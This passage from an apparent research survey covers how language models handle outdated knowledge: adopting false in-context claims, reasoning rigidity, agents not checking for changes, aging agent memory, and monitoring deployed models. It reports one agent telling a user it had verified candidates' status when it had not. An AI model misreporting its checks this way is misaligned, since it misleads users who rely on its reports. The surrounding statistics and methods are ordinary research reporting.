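| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

(The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known subjects as 94.6%, but this is its rate for obscure ones.)

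The last column shows the largest effect. When the models were instead told to use only the document, all five adopted the claim every time. A model with a high rate in the first column may therefore be able to tell that the claim is wrong but adopt it because it treats a document in the prompt as the intended source.

The paper attributes the drop after answering to competition between the model's own answer and the claim. But the drop could also come from the words "New source disagrees", which signaled a conflict and were absent from the first condition. When the prompt gave GPT-5.5 its previous answer without those words, the model still adopted 98% of the claims. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let the model answer first and then present the claim without the warning. DeepSeek's low rates after answering are also harder to interpret because a quarter of its responses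 gave neither answer.

Four of the models clearly resisted more when the subject was well known. This roughly matches the best-gain formula, which gives new evidence less weight when the existing estimate is more reliable. The models had probably seen the well-known facts many times in training and were more likely to have them right.

The wording of a claim also affects how much it persuades a model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 models. Claims attributed to an authority were more persuasive than average, and claims with "might be" or "my brother believes" were less persuasive. These are sensible reactions to stronger and weaker evidence. But commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and the tone people use with small children were also among the most persuasive forms, though neither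 is a reason to believe a claim.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less than smaller ones did, and most models followed them less after instruction tuning. Because the test included no true updates, these results could mean that the models were better at rejecting errors or that they were harder to correct.

### Facts that change often

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that a contradicting text moved models' answers less for changeable facts than for fixed ones, even though facts that change often should be the easiest to update from a text. The evidence comes from DynamicQA, a dataset that her research group published in 2024, with fixed facts, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the text better than how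 well known the fact was, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.27.

The measure could explain part of this, because it is based on Du and colleagues' persuasion score and so depends on where the model starts. Suppose two models give their old answers probabilities of 95% and 50%, and a text lowers both to 5%. Relative to those starting points, their scores are 3.8 and 0.7 bits. A model may well start out less certain about a fact if its training text contains several answers for it. However, DynamicQA found almost no correlation between persuasion and the spread of a model's initial answers, which counts against this explanation.

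*Three Regimes* looked for a similar effect by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but found none. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because its questions were mostly about facts that don't change however often people edit the entry, such as who directed a film. The DynamicQA texts were also altered to create a conflict. Testing how models respond to true reports of a change, such as a new prime minister, would be more useful.

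Tests with artificial texts may exaggerate the problem. Augenstein's group also built DRUID, a dataset that pairs real claims with documents a search would find. These documents rarely conflicted with the models' stored knowledge, and models rejected them less often than they rejected artificial texts. Models made more use of documents from fact-checking sites, possibly because these discuss the claim directly and assertively.

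### Pointing out the conflict

A model that can't determine whether a text or its stored answer is right can still point out the conflict to the user. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro point out such conflicts. The researchers selected 86 of 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health. Each selected question had a plausible wrong answer, and every model got it right at least 80% of the time. Another language model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answers.

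In a multiple-choice test with these documents and two older sets, about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Models usually chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, an older set whose claims are more obviously false. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. All five models were more likely to keep their answer when they mentioned the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and chose the false answer anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat programs often hide, than in the explanation for the user.

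The researchers then put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Models mentioned the conflict nearly every time when the document was implausible, but only about 25% of the time when it was highly plausible. That comparison is partly circular because the models rated the plausibility. A model that finds nothing wrong with a document will tend to rate it as plausible and not mention a conflict.

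Luo and colleagues also ran a control with documents that supported the right answer, and the models objected to these much less often. But such documents agree with what the models had already learned, so they are not true updates. A model that pointed out every disagreement would do well in this study. With true updates, it would make the user do some unnecessary checking, but it wouldn't hide the new information.

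### Conflicts during longer tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. It can notice a conflict early on and fail to mention it in the final answer. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, score agents' handling of conflicts they have already met (whether an agent looks for new evidence at all is a separate matter) on three measures:

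- **Identify** is the F1 score for recognising a conflict before the final answer, on a mixture of tasks with and without one.
- **Solve** is the share of recognised conflicts after which the agent makes another tool call and finishes the task, without repeating any call.
- **Escalate** is the share of wrong final answers, on tasks with a conflict, in which the agent admits uncertainty.

In one test, agents received a question with two passages that contradicted each other. In the control, the passages agreed. The conflict lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in all four set-ups with results. The accuracy of OpenHands, an agent program running GPT-5, fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. If one of the passages is right, an agent that picks one at random should score about 50%, so the scoring or the choice of questions probably accounts for some of the fall.

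Other tasks required long searches, during which conflicts could arise on their own. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had an Identify score of 90.0% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, but when its final answer was wrong, it often didn't mention remaining doubt. Across agents and tasks, the fitted Escalate score fell from about 38% to under 10% as accuracy rose.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, another set of research questions, this raised GPT-5's Escalate score from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The model could evidently express doubt when asked. But Escalate ignores right answers, so an agent that added a warning to everything it wrote would score 100%. A test with only false claims has the same weakness.

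### Solving the familiar problem instead

A model can also override evidence given as a condition in a problem. In one well-known puzzle, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month, the new pairs do the same once they mature, and the totals follow the Fibonacci sequence. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the puzzle so that the rabbits were permanently infertile and their number never grew. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers, changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and gave the Fibonacci answer. Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity.

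Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics, they started with 220 problems from AIME (an American competition) and MATH500 (a standard test set). A language model wrote five variants of each problem, each with an unusual condition that changed both the solution and the answer. Another model and a human expert rejected variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original. This left 84 of the 1,100 variants. The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ideas, mostly with a change that makes the answer trivial.

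Jang and colleagues describe three types of failure. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps reinterpreting a plain question. In "input distrust", it dismisses an unusual condition as a typo or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the conditions.

They measure how far the familiar solution has taken over with the contamination ratio. If the reasoning has *p* paragraphs,

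contamination ratio = (1/*p*) × (number of paragraphs more similar to the original solution than to the modified one).

The similarity is between numerical representations of the texts. Accuracy changed little until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply.

A model can also fail because it missed the condition altogether, which is a different fault. To exclude these cases, Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether they reflected the condition. Their main score, p-pass@1, is the share of right answers among the attempts that did. It allows a comparison of the same model with its long reasoning switched off and on:

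| Model | Modified MATH500: off | Modified MATH500: on | Puzzles: off | Puzzles: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.5% | 27.5% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.5% | 40.4% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.6% | 56.4% | 70.1% | 69.4% |

Reasoning roughly halved Qwen's scores but made almost no difference to Gemini's, so reasoning at length does not always make a model rigid. The score can also hide an advantage of reasoning models, because it leaves out attempts in which the model did not register the condition. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, registered the condition in 98% of its attempts and solved 38% of the puzzles. The ordinary model it was built from registered the condition in only 73% of its attempts and solved 30% of the puzzles, but its score (p-pass@1) was slightly higher.

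Making a model reason less can reduce rigidity but also lower its accuracy on unmodified problems. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 34.6% on the modified MATH500 problems and 88.0% on the originals. Cutting off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised the score on the modified problems to 51.3% but lowered the score on the originals to 68.7%. The best of three added hints worked better overall, raising the score on the modified problems to 46.9% without lowering it on the originals.

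A model is sometimes right to distrust its input, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, because users make typos. But their test contains only conditions that the writer intended, so a model that took every typo literally would not be penalized. This is the reverse of the false-claim problem, and a fair test would include some real mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes flexible reasoning as knowing when to use a strategy as well as how. It cites a study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell trick riddles from literal questions, a task that requires both kinds of question.

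*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports later ReasoningTrap results for three small open models. Neither this study nor the 2025 one covers the leading models of 2026. The best of the three, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved 73% of the puzzles and 57% of the mathematics problems. In the 2025 study, the much larger Qwen3-32B solved 37% of the puzzles with reasoning on. Lee and colleagues filtered the data, so the two studies' scores may not be comparable.

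The researchers also tried to correct rigid reasoning as it happened. Their program detects sudden jumps in the model's internal state. If a jump reverses the direction of the previous change, the program inserts a sentence that prompts the model to reconsider. This raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.1% to 54.6%. In a comparison run, they stopped the reasoning at a jump whenever the model was more than 90% confident of its next token. Accuracy fell to 33.1%; the model was often confident while solving the wrong problem.

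## Do AI agents check whether what they remember is still true?

On 3 January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as replying, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that the editor had seen misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

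The version of ChatGPT in the test had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so it could not have learned about the event in training. But it had a search tool, and when Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. The two tests are hard to compare exactly because journalists had published far more about the raid by 5 January, but the other chatbots' correct answers suggest that there was already enough to find on the first day.

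Searches use computing power and slow down replies, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search. The outcome can vary between attempts. Marcus got a right answer from ChatGPT within hours of Wired getting a wrong one. On the same day as the Tow Center's test, Republic World (2026) found ChatGPT still rejecting the premise, this time while drawing on news reports that it presented as speculative. A few conversations therefore can't show how often a chatbot makes this mistake.

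### Evidence that a model treats as fake

Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes a test that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran on Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. The model answered that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results from 2025, it called them fabrications and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

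Some caution was reasonable, because users can fake screenshots and many models accept false claims too readily. But the model had good reason to accept a later date even without Karpathy's evidence. People can use a model only after it has been trained, and they usually keep using it for months. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so a model with that cutoff could not have been running in 2024.

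Turning on search doesn't always stop this kind of reasoning. *Gemini’s hypothetical present* gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro found real news and treated it as fiction. When asked who led the US Department of War, it generated reasoning that suggested "alternate reality or satire", but it then correctly answered Pete Hegseth. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, so in these cases the reasoning mainly wasted time and computing.

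Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain why only some models doubt the date. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces this doubt largely to fine-tuning. The researchers used 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that it was 2026. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model wrote the example answers. The doubts persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when models from outside Google did.

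Only 734 of the prompts had a date in either Gemini's answer or the alternative. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A developer who wants to correct the habit may therefore need to supply good answers about dates, not just remove bad ones.

### Asking about a change directly and indirectly

Phukan and colleagues built a benchmark, BlindToChange, to measure how often agents fail to look for a change they could easily find. For example, the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027. When asked whether the museum will be open, Gemini 3.1 Pro searches and finds that it won't. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommends the museum without checking.

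The benchmark uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office between February and June 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. Each event has a direct question and indirect requests. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive, and an indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. An indirect request about a departure from office is for mayors of European capitals who could sign a pledge about the "15-minute city". Anne Hidalgo was an obvious choice until she left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March.

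An agent might leave Hoare out by chance, without having learned of his death. To guard against this, the researchers ran each indirect request three times with search turned off and kept it only if the agent recommended the outdated candidate every time. An agent that relies on memory should then nearly always fail, so a right answer with search turned on suggests that it found out about the change. The direct question tests whether the agent can find the news. If it can, but still recommends the outdated candidate when asked indirectly, it probably didn't check.

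Three runs can't guarantee this. An agent that recommends Hoare 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing the filter, and would then leave him out 10% of the time without checking anything. Search results could also suggest other people who take his place on the list. Both effects would make agents look more careful than they are. The effects are probably small, since most responses marked as right still mentioned the person, typically with a note about the change.

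Phukan and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. For seven of them, low effort meant turning reasoning off. All eight models used a shared search tool, and six also used their own company's.

The agents could find the news when asked directly. At high effort, accuracy on direct questions about deaths was at least 96.5% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and search tool. With the companies' own search tools, accuracy on indirect requests about deaths was lower than on direct questions by a median of 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For offices, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. The gap varied widely between models. For deaths at high effort, it was 8.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 51.5 for MiMo V2.5 Pro.

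The size of the drop from direct questions to indirect requests can be misleading without the scores themselves. At low effort with its own tool, Qwen3.7-Max scored 9 points higher on indirect requests than on direct questions about deaths, but only because it got 21% of the direct questions right.

This table shows accuracy on indirect requests with the shared search tool:

| Model | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Offices, low effort | Offices, high effort |
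|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.5% | 60.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31.0% | 77.5% | 48.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | – | 78.0% | – | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.5% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

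(MiMo has no low-effort scores because it kept calling tools without giving an answer.)

In these tests, the instructions gave each model the current date and a knowledge cutoff, and told it to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff, but this general reminder was evidently not enough. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more often because officeholders change routinely.

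### Why agents miss changes they could find

Most failures on requests about deaths happened because the agent didn't check whether the person was still alive. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort with the shared tool, at least 75% of these failures involved either no search or only searches that could not have revealed the death. The artist David Hockney died on 11 June 2026. When a user wanted to commission a new digital landscape, Qwen ran four searches about British iPad art, one of which named Hockney, and then recommended him without checking whether he was alive. For requests about offices, a median of 50% of failures involved no search directly about the change.

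Other agents did check, but their queries returned outdated results. DeepSeek was considering Ed Iskenderian, a hot-rod builder who had died in February 2026, and searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025". It found reports of his recent birthdays, recommended him, and told the user that it had verified the candidates' current status. In a few cases, the agent found the news but didn't use it. GLM-5.1 retrieved a headline reporting the death of the quarterback Craig Morton and still named him as a strong candidate to help with a museum exhibit.

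How often the models searched explains much of the difference in their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort, while no other model exceeded 8%. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort. The median for the other models was 82%.

That comparison could make Claude look better than it is, because a model may choose to search mainly when a change is easy to suspect. GPT-5.4's results are better evidence because they cover the same 200 requests at both levels of effort. At low effort, it got 26.0% right and ran no search for 58.5%. At high effort, it got 90.5% right and searched for 97.5%, with a median of 16 queries. Reasoning could have helped in other ways too, but across seven models, higher effort reduced failures in which the model ran no relevant search by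 an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from searching for changes that the models hadn't looked for at low effort.

### How much checking is enough?

The benchmark covers only two types of event, and it includes only requests for which an agent is sure of an outdated answer. Among the candidate requests about deaths, 5% met this condition for MiMo and 30% for Gemini. A fall of 27.5 points therefore doesn't mean that agents give outdated answers to more than a quarter of ordinary requests. The models also date from the first half of 2026, and Phukan and colleagues don't report results for newer ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

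The event always rules out the obvious candidate, so an agent that refused to recommend anyone would score 100% on the indirect requests, as would one that checked every name at great length. A fairer test would also include requests for which the obvious candidate is still suitable, and would count the agent's searches.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) describes a test that penalises needless searches. The test gives five commercial models textbook questions, which they should answer from memory, and questions about news from 17–18 November 2025, for which they should search. For the textbook questions, its Knowledge Integrity Score counts correct answers given without a search and subtracts needless searches and abstentions. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory, gets five wrong, searches for 20 and abstains on five scores (70 − 20 − 5)/100 = 0.45.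 The study warns that some apparent self-knowledge is sensitivity to the wording of a question. This fits the BlindToChange results, in which models often searched for an event because it was mentioned.

In principle, a search is worth running if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that it reveals a change, *L* is the cost of missing the change, and *c* is the cost of the search. If inviting a dead person to speak is 100 times as costly as a search, an agent should check anyone with more than a 1% chance of having died since its knowledge cutoff. A 90-year-old has roughly a one-in-seven chance of dying within a year, so an agent recommending "veteran" experts should check nearly all of them. For a 30-year-old, the chance is about one in a thousand and the search isn't worth it. Phukan and colleagues similarly recommend considering both the chance that an assumption has gone out of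 date and the damage this would do to the answer.

This rule works only for assumptions that the agent has identified. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve, but the reserve is still open. An agent that checks the opening dates will recommend the reserve, and may never search for droughts.

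### Outdated library calls

Code is a common case of the same problem, because software libraries change after a model's training. *LibEvoBench* found that models do worse when the way to call a library has changed. They also use deprecated calls, which a library's maintainers advise against and may later remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which models used deprecated calls at rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. Deprecated calls often still work for a while, so these aren't failure rates.

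Giving a model current documentation only partly solves the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites a gain of up to 13.5% in success rates when models received documentation for Rust functions they had not seen in training. The 25–38% comes from a different programming language and test, so the two figures can't be combined. Models may also receive the right documentation and not follow it.

The newest documentation is sometimes wrong for the task. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a library, and the leading models of the time solved only about half of the tasks. One task was to write code that calculates a Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering. Newer versions of the PyTorch library include it, but with an older version the programmer has to get it from another library, SciPy. The coding assistant Zencoder failed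 this task even though it could search the web. An agent working on existing software has to check which version the user has installed as well as what the library now offers.

A simpler remedy is to correct the code afterwards. *GitChameleon 2.0* describes a method called ReplaceAPI, which replaces known deprecated calls with current ones and has achieved high fix rates. It doesn't require the model to detect any change, but someone has to keep the list of replacements up to date.

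### When an agent's own notes are out of date

Agents that work with someone for months often keep a memory of earlier sessions, such as saved conversations or notes. This memory can become unreliable even if the model's weights stay the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present a benchmark called AgingBench, which measures four ways this can happen:

- **Compression:** the agent shortens its notes and loses a detail that it later needs.
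- **Interference:** similar entries accumulate, and the agent gives one client's budget as another's.
- **Revision:** a fact changes and the agent uses the old version. For example, a personal planner goes on enforcing a dietary restriction that the user has lifted.
- **Maintenance:** a routine operation, such as replacing the model that maintains the memory, removes facts that the agent had stored.

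Failed revision is a form of overstay because the agent keeps using an assumption that is no longer true. In the BlindToChange tests the agent had to discover the change itself, whereas here the user has already told it.

Zhu and colleagues simulated 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens of conversation, in six settings such as personal planning and software development. They tested ten memory systems with several models, and the table shows results for six of the systems. "Outdated" is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old version, and "lost" is the share of facts that were no longer in its memory at the end.

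| Memory system | Outdated, GPT-6 Luna | Outdated, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Lost, GPT-6 Luna | Lost, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 54% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 85% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 22% | 8% | 24% |
| Self-managed | 6% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| SimpleMem | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Consolidating | 4% | 13% | 97% | 88% |

Naive RAG stores every conversation and searches them when the user asks something. It loses nothing, but its searches often return an old version of a fact and miss the current one. A better model doesn't help much with this. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to the much newer GPT-6 Luna reduced the outdated share only from 57% to 54%. In the self-managed system, where the model writes its own notes, the same switch reduced it from 50% to 6%. The consolidating system repeatedly rewrites its memory. It usually has the latest version of facts that changed,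 but it loses most of the facts that didn't.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best on all four measures. This is true, but with Claude Haiku 5.5 the self-managed system lost no more than 4% on any of them, and SimpleMem no more than 6%, so the trade-off may matter less with newer models. Fifty sessions is a fairly short test, though the self-managed system still handled revisions well in tests with 200.

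Replacing the model can do harm even when the new one is better overall. Switching the consolidating system from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 after 30 sessions caused it to lose an extra 64% of stored facts compared with a run that kept the old model.

To find out where a wrong answer comes from, Zhu and colleagues repeat the test with more help. Let *A*₁ be the agent's normal accuracy, *A*₂ its accuracy when the tester hands it the relevant entries from its own memory, and *A*₃ its accuracy when the tester hands it the relevant parts of the original conversations. Then

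retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁,

writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂,

use error = 1 − *A*₃.

If the three accuracies are 50%, 80% and 95%, then 30 percentage points of the error come from retrieval, 15 from what the agent wrote down, and 5 from how it used the information. In that case, improving the memory search would help most. The entries include old versions as well as the current one, so the agent still has to work out which to use.

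Even with the full history in the prompt, agents often failed to work out how many times a fact had changed or what it had been before.

Most of these tests use direct questions about the fact. Zhu and colleagues also rephrased some of the questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", which requires the agent to remember which gym the user goes to. Accuracy fell on these tasks across the memory systems they tested, much as it did in BlindToChange when the request didn't mention the event. Most of the wrong replies looked like finished work, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

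## How can an outdated model be caught while it is in use?

The basic test for staleness needs current examples with known outcomes, but while a model is in use, those outcomes often arrive late. Fraud may go unnoticed until a customer disputes a payment weeks later, and a bank finds out about a default months after making the loan. Other outcomes are never known, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

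### What a delay costs

Suppose a fraud model makes 100 predictions a day and 10% of them are wrong, until a change on day 0 doubles the error rate to 20%. The company tracks the average error rate over the latest 30 days of outcomes and raises an alarm at 15%. If outcomes arrive immediately, the alarm goes off on day 15, when half of those 30 days fall after the change. If each outcome takes 60 days to arrive, the alarm goes off on day 75, after the model has made 750 extra mistakes instead of 150.

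The delay also makes the tracked error misleading after the model is replaced. If the company replaces the model on day 75, outcomes of the old model's predictions keep arriving until day 135, so the tracked error continues rising to 20% and stays there for weeks. The company can tell the two models' errors apart by recording which version made each prediction.

Rare events make the wait longer. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, work out how many recent examples a monitor must cover to have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of including one confirmed case:

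*W* ≥ Δ + ln(1/*δ*) / (−ln(1 − *pb*)).

Here Δ is the delay, counted in examples, *p* is the share of examples that are cases, and *b* is the share whose outcome anyone checks. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the company checks every payment immediately, it needs 299 payments for a 95% chance of confirming at least one fraud. A 60-day delay at 100 payments a day raises this to 6,299. If the company also checks only a tenth of payments, it needs 8,995. A useful estimate of how much fraud the model catches would take many more payments, because it requires more than one confirmed fraud.

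### Missing outcomes

Missing outcomes can distort the measurement as well as delay it. Suppose a model blocks 80 of 100 fraudulent payments. Customers eventually dispute the 20 that got through, but the company investigates only a tenth of the blocked payments and so confirms only eight frauds among them. The model caught eight of the 28 confirmed frauds, so its recall (the share of frauds it catches) appears to be 29% when it is actually 80%.

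Prati and de Faria simulated a policy of this kind. When they used only confirmed outcomes, they underestimated recall by 43 percentage points, but when outcomes were delayed and none were missing, the estimate changed by less than one point. To reduce the error, they fill in each missing outcome with the model's own probability, corrected using the outcomes that have arrived, and replace it when the real outcome comes in. In the simulation, this cut the error in recall to about one point.

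That result is less useful for catching outdated models than it looks, because the simulated data never changed and the estimates came from the true probabilities plus a little noise. An outdated model's probabilities are wrong, and the correction can't account for this until outcomes arrive. If the delay is longer than the monitoring window, the measured performance is calculated entirely from the model's own probabilities. On real card payments with simulated delays and investigations, the method still underestimated recall by 14 points, compared with 42 when only confirmed outcomes were used.

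A simpler correction is to investigate a random tenth of the blocked payments and count each one ten times. The eight confirmed frauds then count as 80, which gives the right recall of 80%. In Prati and de Faria's tests on card payments and network attacks, this kind of weighting gave estimates within half a percentage point of the true recall when they counted the whole history. The estimates became very noisy on the card payments when they gave more weight to recent data, because few investigated frauds remained.

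### Signals from recent outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the monitor needs a score that gets worse when the model's probabilities go wrong. A proper score is one that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

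*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the score a perfect forecaster would get, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability. Suppose a model gives a group of loans a 20% risk of default and the true risk rises from 20% to 40%. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.28. Of that increase, 0.08 comes from outcomes that are harder for anyone to predict and only 0.04 from the outdated probability. Since nobody knows *q* in practice, separating the two requires a reference model.

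F1 is a poor basis for an alarm because it depends on how common the positive cases are, as it did with the malware detectors. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.36 when the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%, while recall and specificity barely changed.

Calibration needs to be checked within each group, because errors in different groups can offset each other. If a model expects 50 cancellations among domestic guests and 50 among foreign ones, and the real numbers are 75 and 25, its total of 100 is correct even though both group predictions are off by 25.

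Runs of errors with the same sign are another warning, since a model that adjusts too slowly keeps missing in one direction. Some runs happen by chance, though. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a run of eight with the same sign occurs about once in 250 observations, so a company that forecasts daily should expect one or two a year.

### Two running alarms

Trigg's tracking signal puts a number on this kind of bias. It divides a smoothed average of the errors by a smoothed average of their absolute sizes:

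*E*ₜ = *γe*ₜ + (1 − *γ*)*E*ₜ₋₁,

*M*ₜ = *γ*|*e*ₜ| + (1 − *γ*)*M*ₜ₋₁,

tracking signal = *E*ₜ / *M*ₜ.

The result lies between −1 and 1. It stays near zero when the errors cancel out and moves towards −1 or 1 when they all have the same sign.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the errors after subtracting a small allowance *k* from each:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*).

It raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*. This version detects forecasts that are too low, and a second sum with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too high. The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of this method.

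Here are both on an invented series of forecast errors, in percent, that changes after the fourth error. The settings are *γ* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *h* = 8, and the tracking signal's limit is 0.7. The starting values are *E* = 0, *M* = 2 and *S* = 0.

| Forecast | Error | Tracking signal | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.21 | 0 |
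| 5 | +4 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 6 | +6 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 7 | +3 | 0.60 | **10** |
| 8 | +5 | **0.72** | 14 |

CUSUM raises its alarm at the third error after the change, and the tracking signal at the fourth. That order depends on the alarm limits. At this setting, the tracking signal has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 when the errors are pure noise, so even a limit of 0.7 isn't very strict.

The tracking signal and CUSUM also respond to different errors. If a model's predictions are always 0.5% too low, the tracking signal will eventually get close to 1, even though the error may be too small to matter. CUSUM stays at zero because each error is smaller than the allowance. Both can miss errors that double in size but keep alternating in sign, so it makes sense to also track a score such as the Brier score or the squared error. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions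 earlier work that used CUSUM charts to monitor the performance of medical AI over time.

### Comparing inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many companies compare their current distribution with the one in the training data. A common measure is the population stability index. It sorts an input into bins and compares the old share *p*ᵢ of each bin with the new share *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

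The population stability index is 0.04 when an even split between two kinds of customer becomes 60/40, and 0.17 when it becomes 70/30. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, treat 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate instability and anything higher as severe.

Testing every input this way produces many false alarms. With 20 independent inputs that haven't changed and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test raises an alarm. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) tests only the inputs with above-average importance to the model. It reports that retraining only after these alarms avoided labelling 30,000 examples in records of computer jobs and 260,000 in records of disk failures, with performance similar to retraining on a schedule.

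Even a correct alarm shows only that the inputs have changed. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of domestic guests and 10% of foreign guests, and the share of domestic guests falls from 75% to 25%. The index is 1.1, more than four times the level for severe instability, yet the error rate is still 10%.

A tiny shift can be much more harmful if it moves the inputs toward cases the model handles badly. Suppose ordinary fraud makes up 0.5% of payments and the model catches 90% of it, but misses every case of a new trick that makes up 0.1%. Its recall is 0.45/0.6 = 75%. If the new trick grows to 0.5% of payments, recall drops to 45%, but the index for the type of payment is still below 0.01.

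### Disagreement between models

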